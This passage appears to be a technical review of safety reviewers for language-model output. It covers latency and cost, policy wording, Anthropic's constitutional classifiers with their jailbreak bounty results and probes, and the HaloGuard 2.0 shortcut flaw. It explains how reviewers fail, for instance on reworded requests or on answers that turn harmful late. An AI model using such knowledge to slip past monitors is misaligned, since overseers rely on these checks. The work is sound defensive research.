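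A reviewer model takes much longer to write text than to read it, so longer answers add delay. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a reviewer for AI agents' actions that took 1.57 seconds to produce a verdict with a reason, averaging 78 tokens. Llama Guard 3, an older reviewer from Meta, took 0.15 seconds to write three tokens on the same type of processor. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), also about agents' actions, a reviewer that generates its answer as text had 8.81 times the median latency of one that classifies directly. Their accuracy was practically the same, at 93.4% and 93.7%. The models in both comparisons also differ in other ways, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much time a written answer adds.

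*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model took a median of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds to check each chatbot answer before release. The input filter in the same system took 11 to 15 milliseconds. A full evaluation on 520 prompts cost $2 to $3, or around half a cent per prompt. The check alone cost less, because that total includes writing about 240 new rules for the filter.

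*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, timed gpt-oss-safeguard and other guard models, including NVIDIA's own. But the testers gave the models only requests, without answers, so the timings don't cover the longer texts that a draft reviewer has to read.

OpenAI does not say how long a gpt-oss-safeguard check takes, but says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches. To limit this, it screens content with small classifiers first, as in the cascades described earlier. In some cases it also runs the reasoning model in the background and intervenes only if the model finds a problem, which removes the wait but may let the user read part of a bad answer.

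OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a slower reviewer that reads its rules at run time. A reviewer of this kind therefore makes most sense for a rule that is new, changes often or has few labelled examples. For a stable rule with heavy traffic, training a dedicated classifier may well be worth the effort.

### How precise the rules need to be

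OpenAI advises operators to avoid words like "generally", to say which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to keep a policy to about 400 to 600 tokens. The model can handle around 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that shorter policies work better.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco use a constitution of more than 300 lines for harassment alone. The reviewer should flag a conversation only if it finds all three of a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. The constitution also contains exclusions, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases.

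The two researchers had six models label real ChatGPT conversations twice, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the full constitution. They then counted how often each of the other five models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6. These are the results for whether the user intended harassment, per 1,000 conversations:

| Model compared with Claude Opus 4.6 | One-paragraph definition | Full constitution |
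|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |

The paper's headline claim that detailed rules cut disagreement by up to 57 times comes from GPT-5.4 Mini, whose disagreement fell from 22.9 to 0.4. That is the largest of 30 reductions, one for each combination of five models, three categories of harm, and two labels (the user's intent and the content of the conversation). The smallest is about 1.5 times, for hateful content, which even a short definition captures fairly well.

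The longer rules helped mostly by settling cases that a one-paragraph rule leaves open, such as abuse of a fictional character. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, often failed to apply the exclusions in the longer rules. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus didn't. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did much better, despite OpenAI's advice about length. That doesn't show the advice is wrong, since Berlin and Swanda measured agreement, gave the model one category at a time and set its reasoning effort to high.

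Reviewers also agree easily when they flag very little, since two reviewers that never flag anything agree perfectly. The harassment constitution limits flags to unambiguous cases, which left as few as 16 positive conversations in some of the tests. Some of the improvement in agreement probably comes from this low rate of flagging.

Reviewers can also agree because they are all following the same bad rule. The first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 65% of what human annotators had labelled as harassment. Most of the misses were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians, which all four annotators considered harassment. After several rounds of revision, the constitution still missed 48%, with an F1 of 0.65. (The annotators weren't always right either. Three of the four didn't flag a request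 for a pirated film as non-violent crime, even though the rules they were using explicitly listed piracy.)

Rewording a rule can change a reviewer's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a policy for judging AI agents and had three annotators confirm that the meaning was unchanged. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes caused by asking the same question again. For three of the four small models tested, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions into a section at the start. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than repeating the question did. All four small models also responded to real changes in the rules, with a switch from a strict policy to a lenient one changing 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always towards safe.

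The rest of the prompt also affects the reviewer's verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a judge labeled more answers harmful when its instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The study had no correct labels, so its results don't establish which wording was better. An operator who edits a prompt should therefore rerun the reviewer on drafts with known labels, even if the edit looks cosmetic.

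Some rules can't be applied reliably however well the operator words them. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests at Mozilla.ai on answers to refugees and asylum seekers. The reviewers often approved answers they couldn't check, such as a referral to a charity that might not exist, and their scores differed between identical policies in English and Farsi. With web search, a reviewer could check such claims, but its verdict matched that of a reviewer without search 90% of the time. Each check by Claude Sonnet 4.6 also took about four tool calls, which would make users wait considerably longer.

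## Anthropic's constitution-trained classifiers, 2025 to 2026

An operator can also use written rules once, to produce labelled examples, and then train a reviewer on those examples. The finished reviewer doesn't need the rules in its input, so each check takes less compute. Anthropic has protected Claude models with reviewers of this kind since May 2025. Its two papers on the method cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower scope than a general content policy.

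### From a constitution to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a constitution that lists both restricted content, such as ways to acquire or purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Anthropic's announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that the rules should allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted list was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals, presumably because a classifier trained only on restricted content can easily learn to flag anything about chemicals.

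The team turns the lists into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without any training to refuse writes requests that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to those requests, and another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Language models translate, paraphrase and restyle the examples without changing their meaning, so the labels stay correct. They also write disguised requests modelled on known attacks.
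4. The team adds harmless material from contractors and fine-tunes a Claude model on the whole collection.

The third step should help the classifier catch rephrased answers, because a classifier trained on many wordings of the same forbidden answer is less likely to rely on any one of them. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of transformation, more data and a larger classifier each generally improved detection.

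Anthropic's system uses two classifiers, an input filter that reads the request and a separate reviewer that reads only the answer. After every token, the reviewer estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The system can't reverse a stop, so the highest estimate determines whether it stops an answer. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring each position separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

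### The 2025 results

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. They had ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for use in a product.

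One comparison from the prototype comes close to measuring an incremental catch rate. Sharma and colleagues counted how many of a sample of the participants' prompts succeeded with different parts of the system switched on. About 14% succeeded with trained refusal alone, 2% with the input filter added, and 0.5% with the output reviewer added too. The reviewer therefore stopped roughly three quarters of the violations that had got past the other two.

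That is encouraging, but the thresholds were the ones that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system that flags so much is bound to catch a lot. The participants also wrote their prompts while both classifiers were running, so the prompts aren't typical of requests that happen to fool an input filter. Many of the highest-scoring reports used requests reworded to sound harmless. Sharma and colleagues think that these mainly exploited the automatic grader and that many of the answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

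The team then built a usable version, which covered only chemical weapons. They expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and based the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. Anthropic reported that 86% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

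The refusal figure is imprecise because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. It also depends heavily on the scope of the rules. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the broader constitution from the bug bounty, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

The team also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the reviewer, with and without written reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these prompted reviewers, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. A dedicated classifier suits weapons rules because they are stable and apply to heavy traffic.

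In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of the chemical-weapons version to the public. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

### Reading the request and the answer together

An answer can look harmless to a reviewer that hasn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the two separate classifiers with one exchange classifier that reads both the request and the answer. It first checks the request alone, then checks the whole exchange each time the drafting model writes another batch of tokens. The server stores the classifier's earlier work, so the classifier doesn't have to start again with every batch.

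The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team took an input filter based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and let it read the answer as well. It cost about 50% more to run than the separate classifiers, which had used a much smaller model to read the answers.

To compare the designs, the team paid outsiders to attack them and counted serious failures. A serious failure was a method that got usable answers to more than five of eight questions. An answer was usable if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. The separate classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. Four of the 13 methods worked on all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took 27 hours on average to find. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

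The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading both sides of the conversation, because the exchange classifier also used a larger model to judge answers. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers are harder to fool.

### Cutting the cost with a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues next put one exchange classifier in front of a more accurate one. The first uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates roughly 10% of traffic to it. By the cascade formula given earlier, the two together use 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units of compute per exchange, where one unit is a single run of the first classifier. The first classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share the team reports.

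The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the two-stage design. Switching to a classifier based on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, with a more efficient set-up, had already cut compute by a factor of 3, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8.

The team set the first check's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. This check also monitors the answer as the drafting model writes it, so the system can still escalate an exchange if a rephrased request looks harmless at first but the answer starts to become harmful.

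### A probe inside the drafting model

The first classifier still accounted for most of the cascade's computation, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token and normally discards them. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. They estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

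The probe is difficult to train because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. Harmful answers often begin with a harmless paragraph. If the probe were trained to score these answers as harmful from the first word, it would learn to flag openings that also appear in harmless answers.

The team made two changes to deal with this. First, they average the score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't set off an alarm. Then they weight the positions unequally when they add up the probe's errors:

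loss = sum of (e^*z* × error) / sum of e^*z*

Here *z* is the averaged score at one position, *error* is the usual penalty for disagreeing with the label, and both sums run over all positions. Suppose a harmful answer has a harmless opening that scores −4 and a harmful passage that scores 3. The passage has a weight of e^3, or about 20, and the opening e^−4, or about 0.02. The opening makes up only 0.1% of the total weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for rating it harmless. If the whole answer is harmless, the score of 3 still gets nearly all the weight, so training penalises the probe heavily for the false alarm. This suits streaming review, where one false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

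On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, each change improved the probe, and it did best with both. Its attack success rate was then about 1.4%, better than the cascade's low-compute classifier and nearly as good as its high-compute one. All three were set to refuse 0.1% of chats in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which would be a serious drawback if it were used alone.

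A probe works only with the drafting model whose activations it was trained on, so every new model needs a new probe. An operator who rents a model through an ordinary text interface can't see the activations and so can't use a probe.

### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

Language models often make the same mistakes, which weakens any second check. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between a probe and a classifier. When they ranked the attack exchanges by each system's score, the probe's ranking differed more from the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the lower-compute classifier's did, even though all three systems had learned from the same kind of data.

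A likely reason is that the probe and the two classifiers use different evidence. The classifiers interpret the text themselves, while the probe uses what the drafting model has already computed about the exchange. Wording that misleads the classifiers may leave those computations largely unchanged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, makes the stronger claim that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output.

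Tests of the combined scores are better evidence than the correlation. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and also beat a pair of classifiers that cost more to run. The team chose the best weights on the same exchanges used for the test, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. The rankings don't give the error correlation needed for the earlier formula, because two systems can rank exchanges differently and still miss the same attacks.

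### The production system

The final design works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange while the drafting model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The combined score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score thus still carries slightly more than half the weight after the case goes to the classifier. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, chosen here for illustration, the answer would continue, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score.

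In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second check cleared about 99% of the escalations. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to computing when it guards Claude Opus 4.

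Most of the compute saving comes from running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on only 5.5% of traffic. If the separate classifiers used 100 units of compute, the Haiku 4.5 classifier would use about 50 on all traffic and just under 3 on 5.5% of it. The reported figure is 3.5.

### What 21 failures can show

The table below gives the four designs in order. Computing is relative to the separate classifiers.

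| System | Guarded model | Computing | Serious failures / queries | Failures per thousand queries | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

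The failure rate falls at every step and is nearly four times lower at the end than at the start. Anthropic says the exchange classifier alone cut successful attempts by more than half. But there were only 21 failures in total, so chance could have a large effect on these rates.

At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 queries would produce 4.2 failures on average. If failures occur independently, the chance of seeing two or fewer is

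e^−4.2 × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2² / 2) ≈ 0.21

A system no better than the separate classifiers would have matched the exchange classifier's result about 20% of the time, the cascade's 5% of the time and the production system's 12% of the time. These three later systems all read the request and the answer together, and they had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 4% to 5% of the time.

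That is decent evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but it gives almost no indication of which is hardest. If the production system were only as robust as the cascade, it would still have had one failure or none about half the time. The reason to prefer the production system is its lower cost, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The tests also changed. The four systems guarded three different models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is. For the cascade and the production system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made failures easier to find. But the researchers also cut the rewards for methods that worked on fewer questions, so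 some participants may not have reported those.

The measured failure rate also depends on who tests the classifiers. Experts working outside the bounty, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on an automated attacker tested against three generations of the company's biological-weapons classifiers, with eight questions for each. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The rates in the table probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could find.

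### Reading the refusal rates

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The baseline is the 0.38-point increase from 2025, which came from those 19 extra refusals and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. The separate classifiers that Anthropic later deployed refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from them is about a third. The production system refuses more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

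The rates are all low, which matters more than the differences between them. They count every refusal, right or wrong, so the false positive rates can hardly be higher. In the first section's example, where 0.1% of drafts broke the rules, a reviewer with 80% recall needed a false positive rate of about 0.08% for half its flags to be correct. All four systems are below that. But serious requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand, so most of the refusals could still be mistakes.

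### Wider filters in 2026

Rates this low depend on filtering a narrow range of topics. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the filters. A session can contain many queries, so that figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, but users would clearly notice these filters far more often.

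When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. It then narrowed the filter over several weeks by rewriting the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, asking experts for comments, making new training data and retraining the classifier. In August it reported that the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model had fallen by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful requests, but it gave no miss rate in its announcement, so it's unclear whether the new classifier misses more of them than the old one did.

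By autumn, Anthropic was giving broader filters to more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have filters to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. The more capable Opus 5.5 has broader filters, which also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, though they produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

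The cybersecurity filter follows the production design closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that helps decide the suspicious cases. The team trained the classifier on a set of violating exchanges expanded with automated attacks, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

In one benchmark of long tasks, the model tried to exploit known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. An agent can get a fair amount done in 27 turns, so a 99% catch rate is less reassuring than it would be for a chatbot's answers.

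Outside testers found the cybersecurity filter hard but not impossible to break. A public bounty on Claude Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards, drew about 100,000 attempts. These produced two methods that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had more success. They got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours, and with about two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack. By the time Fable 5 was released, they had not reliably gotten the model to complete long tasks.

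Some of the worst gaps came from how the classifiers were deployed rather than how accurate they were. During the prototype's bug bounty, a programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the reviewer had flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the bug. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap. Its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web put the number of unchecked conversations at 133 million (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

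## HaloGuard 2.0 and the reviewer that judged the question instead of the answer

Anthropic keeps its streaming classifiers private, so outsiders can't examine what they respond to. In November 2026, Astroware AI released an open reviewer of a similar kind. *HaloGuard 2.0*, the company's report, explains that the first version had learned to judge the user's request and largely ignored the answer it was supposed to check. This is an especially serious flaw in a second layer, because the input filter has already judged the request.

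### A score for every token

HaloGuard 2.0 is tiny for a reviewer, with 0.8 billion parameters. Its developers took the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B and replaced the part that writes text with a layer that outputs the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. The reviewer first reads a short policy and the user's request, then gives a new probability after every token of the answer.

HaloGuard 2.0's training data follow a constitution of 46 policies, split into 2,940 subcategories. The developers first wrote it for HaloGuard 1.0, which Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B* describes as a family of classifiers for input prompts. An operator can therefore use HaloGuard 1.0 as the input filter and HaloGuard 2.0 as the reviewer, and compare their verdicts under the same policies.

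The reviewer fires at token *t*, and the operator's system can then stop the answer, if

*p*(*t*) ≥ 0.975, or both *p*(*t* − 1) ≥ 0.70 and *p*(*t*) ≥ 0.70

where *p*(*t*) is the probability after that token. Scores of 0.30, 0.82 and 0.41 let the answer continue, because the 0.82 stands alone. Scores of 0.30, 0.74 and 0.78 stop it at the third token. The higher threshold is there for very short harmful answers, which a rule that waits for a long run of high scores can never catch. Benchmarks contain few such answers, so they tend to hide the problem.

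Training a reviewer like this requires a label for every token, so the developers mark an onset in each unsafe answer, the start of the earliest passage that makes it unsafe. If an answer about pesticide poisoning describes symptoms for three paragraphs and then explains how to make the poison, the onset is where the manufacturing instructions begin. All earlier tokens are labeled safe and all later ones unsafe. In the first round of training, mistakes within 16 tokens of an onset counted five times as much as others, to teach the reviewer when to flag an answer.

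### One request, two answers

Harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests, so a reviewer can do well on an ordinary benchmark without reading the answers closely. To test for this, the developers made 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one request and two answers, one that turns harmful part-way through and one that stays safe. The reviewer gets a pair right only if it fires on the unsafe answer and stays silent on the safe one. These are the results for the first version, with counts worked out from the reported percentages:

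| Reviewer fires on | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe answer only (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both answers | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither answer | 134 | 40.4% |
| The safe answer only | 0 | 0% |

In 286 of the 332 pairs, the reviewer gave both answers the same verdict. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so the request is the obvious explanation for the matching verdicts. When the reviewer flagged an unsafe answer, it also typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

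*HaloGuard 2.0* also treats the zero in the last row as evidence that the reviewer ignored the answers, because a reviewer that read them would sometimes get a pair backwards. This seems mistaken, since a reviewer that read the answers perfectly would never get a pair backwards, and one that read only the request would have no pairs in the first row. The first version got forty-six pairs right and none backwards, which suggests that it did read the answers a little.

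Firing early doesn't prove that a reviewer is judging the question, because it may be able to predict where the answer is heading. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a reviewer called StreamGuard to do this. Their example is an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains nothing usable yet but will probably become harmful. Such predictions can work. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a probe that scored openings in which nothing harmful had yet appeared. When a model continued the highest-scoring openings, 43% of the continuations turned unsafe, compared with about 2% for the lowest-scoring ones.

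But HaloGuard's first version was poor at predicting which answers would turn unsafe. It raised 350 alarms on the matched pairs, and 152 of them were on answers that stayed safe, compared with the 175 expected if it had raised alarms at random.

On the benchmarks, the reviewer also judged the request instead of the answer. An intermediate version raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens of the answer. After one token, safe answers that the reviewer later flagged scored 0.59, while other safe answers scored 0.24. One token carries so little information that most of this gap must come from the request.

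If a user rewords a forbidden request and the input filter lets it through, a reviewer that judges the request will probably also find the wording harmless and pass the answer. The overlap between the two layers' errors could be especially large with HaloGuard, because the requests in the reviewer's first training set came from the pool the developers had built for the input filter. This would push the error correlation in the earlier two-layer formula towards 1. The reviewer would still add false alarms, for instance by flagging a polite refusal because the question sounded dangerous.

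The request is also a poor guide to what a particular model will write. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer the same 6,000 prompts. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. Part of that gap comes from the labels, since many "malicious" prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions and didn't ask for anything dangerous. The differences between models are stronger evidence, since at least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

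### How the training data taught the shortcut

The first training set had 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were unsafe. In 97.8% of the unsafe ones, the harm started at the first token. So the reviewer had to learn to output "unsafe" after seeing only the request and perhaps the word "Sure", when the best it could do was judge the request. That guess was also right for most of the remaining tokens, so training did little to make the reviewer use the rest of the answer.

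The request alone can't have been enough to classify the answers, though, because at least 45% of the answers to harmful requests in the training set were safe. Many of these were refusals, which are usually recognizable from their first few words, so the reviewer may well have learned to combine the request with the opening of the answer. This would work on ordinary answers but fail on the matched pairs, where both answers open harmlessly.

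*SingProbe Technical Report* describes much the same problem in public safety datasets. Most of their unsafe answers turn harmful near the start, so a reviewer can appear effective by reacting to the request or to early wording cues.

Some reviewer models seem to rely on the request much more than others. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on requests with their answers, then tested them with the answers withheld. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and would be about 0.036 for random guessing on their data. Llama Guard 3, the most accurate of the five, fell from 0.885 to 0.052, so it had been relying almost entirely on the answer. The other four kept more than half of their scores without seeing any answers.

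Given only the first 30% of an answer, the same classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their scores on complete answers. Mishra and colleagues see this as good news because a system can stop a bad answer early, which holds when the harm is clear from the start. But a dataset in which few answers turn harmful late can't show how well a reviewer would handle those that do.

### Repairing it with paired answers

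The developers first tried to fix the problem by relabeling 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the reviewer began to treat whole topics as safe. They then paired every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same request, similar in vocabulary and length.

In the next attempt, different models wrote the two halves of each pair. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on the matched-pair test from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The reviewer had probably learned, at least partly, to recognise which model had written the answer, so a high score on matched pairs can also come from a shortcut. From then on, the developers had the same model write both halves.

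The final corrective set has 106,043 answers, about half of them unsafe. Of the unsafe ones, 51.2% begin with harmless text, such as a caveat or an overview. The developers generated each harmless opening and its harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful text began.

They then trained a copy of the first version on this set alone. In an early round the copy did worse on the benchmarks than the original, with an F1 of 69.1 against 72.8. It had largely unlearned the shortcut, but its scores had bunched together, so no threshold separated safe from unsafe answers as well as before. Retraining from scratch on all the data did little better, at 70.7. Averaging the two models worked:

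released weight = ½ × original weight + ½ × corrected weight

If a weight is 0.2 in the original and 0.6 in the corrected copy, it becomes 0.4 in the released model. This produces a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run. Average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912 across 12,347 answers.

Averaging also brought back some of the original fault. In a comparison from an earlier round, the equal average detected 47.6% of cases where harm began mid-answer, while the corrected copy alone detected 72.6%. The average had the higher F1, at 81.0 against 76.3. An operator mainly concerned with answers that turn harmful late might prefer a mixture with more of the corrected copy.

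*HaloGuard 2.0* gives no matched-pair score for the released model, although that test exposed the problem. The benchmark results suggest that the repair helped, since the largest gains were on XSTest and WildGuardTest, where most of the answers are safe replies to alarming-sounding requests. The developers ran all these tests themselves. They had finalised the matched pairs beforehand, but the pairs came from the same pipeline as the corrective data, which would favour any model trained on that data.

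### Comparison with other open reviewers

The table shows F1 on the six English benchmarks. *HaloGuard 2.0* takes the other reviewers' scores from earlier reports.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 2.0, first version | HaloGuard 2.0, released | Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Shieldstral (3B) | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.6 | 96.4 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
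| SafeRLHF | 71.7 | 81.7 | 62.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| BeaverTails | 72.3 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| XSTest | 68.0 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 87.2 | 75.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 58.9 | 71.9 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Average | 72.8 | 83.6 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.6 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Streaming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

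HaloGuard 2.0 narrowly comes first, with an average of 83.63 against 83.57 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, which has five times as many parameters and reads the whole answer before deciding. But the developers chose HaloGuard's two firing thresholds on these same benchmarks. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, its average was 83.3, below Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's.

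Even 83.3 may overstate the reviewer's performance on other tests, because its training targeted these six benchmarks. The developers had studied the first version's errors on them and generated new training examples of the same kinds, though they screened out copies and near-copies of the test items.

The lead also comes from two benchmarks, HarmBench and SafeRLHF. On the other four, HaloGuard 2.0 averages 81.0, behind both Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B at 83.5 and the smaller 0.6B version at 81.8. So HaloGuard is competitive for its size, but the claim that it is the strongest open streaming reviewer depends a lot on which benchmarks are averaged.

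The closest comparison is Qwen3Guard, from the team behind the Qwen models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of reviewer. The Gen models write a verdict on a complete request or answer. The Stream models score every token and trigger after two flagged tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 uses an extended version of that rule. Both types can also label a text "controversial", and the operator decides whether that counts as unsafe. The scores in the table count it as unsafe.

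Zhao and colleagues find the onset in an existing unsafe answer by testing each token in turn:

1. They cut the answer off after the token and have several language models continue it.
2. A Gen model judges the completed answers. The token is a candidate if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
3. Another language model reads only the text up to that token and decides whether it is already unsafe.

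The first token to pass both checks becomes the onset. The third step matters because models may go on to write harmful text in a harmful conversation, however the answer begins. Without that step, a harmful request could move the onset to the start of the answer and teach the reviewer the shortcut again.

The Stream models seem to flag unsafe text promptly. Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 unsafe answers, and in about 86% of them the first alarm fell within that sentence. Kavumba and colleagues repeated the test with several versions. The alarm came by the end of the marked sentence in 88% to 91% of the answers and never came in 6% to 11%.

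This test can hardly detect the shortcut, because it contains no safe answers and 91% of its answers are harmful from the first sentence. A reviewer that judged only the request and flagged the answer at its first token would get an excellent score.

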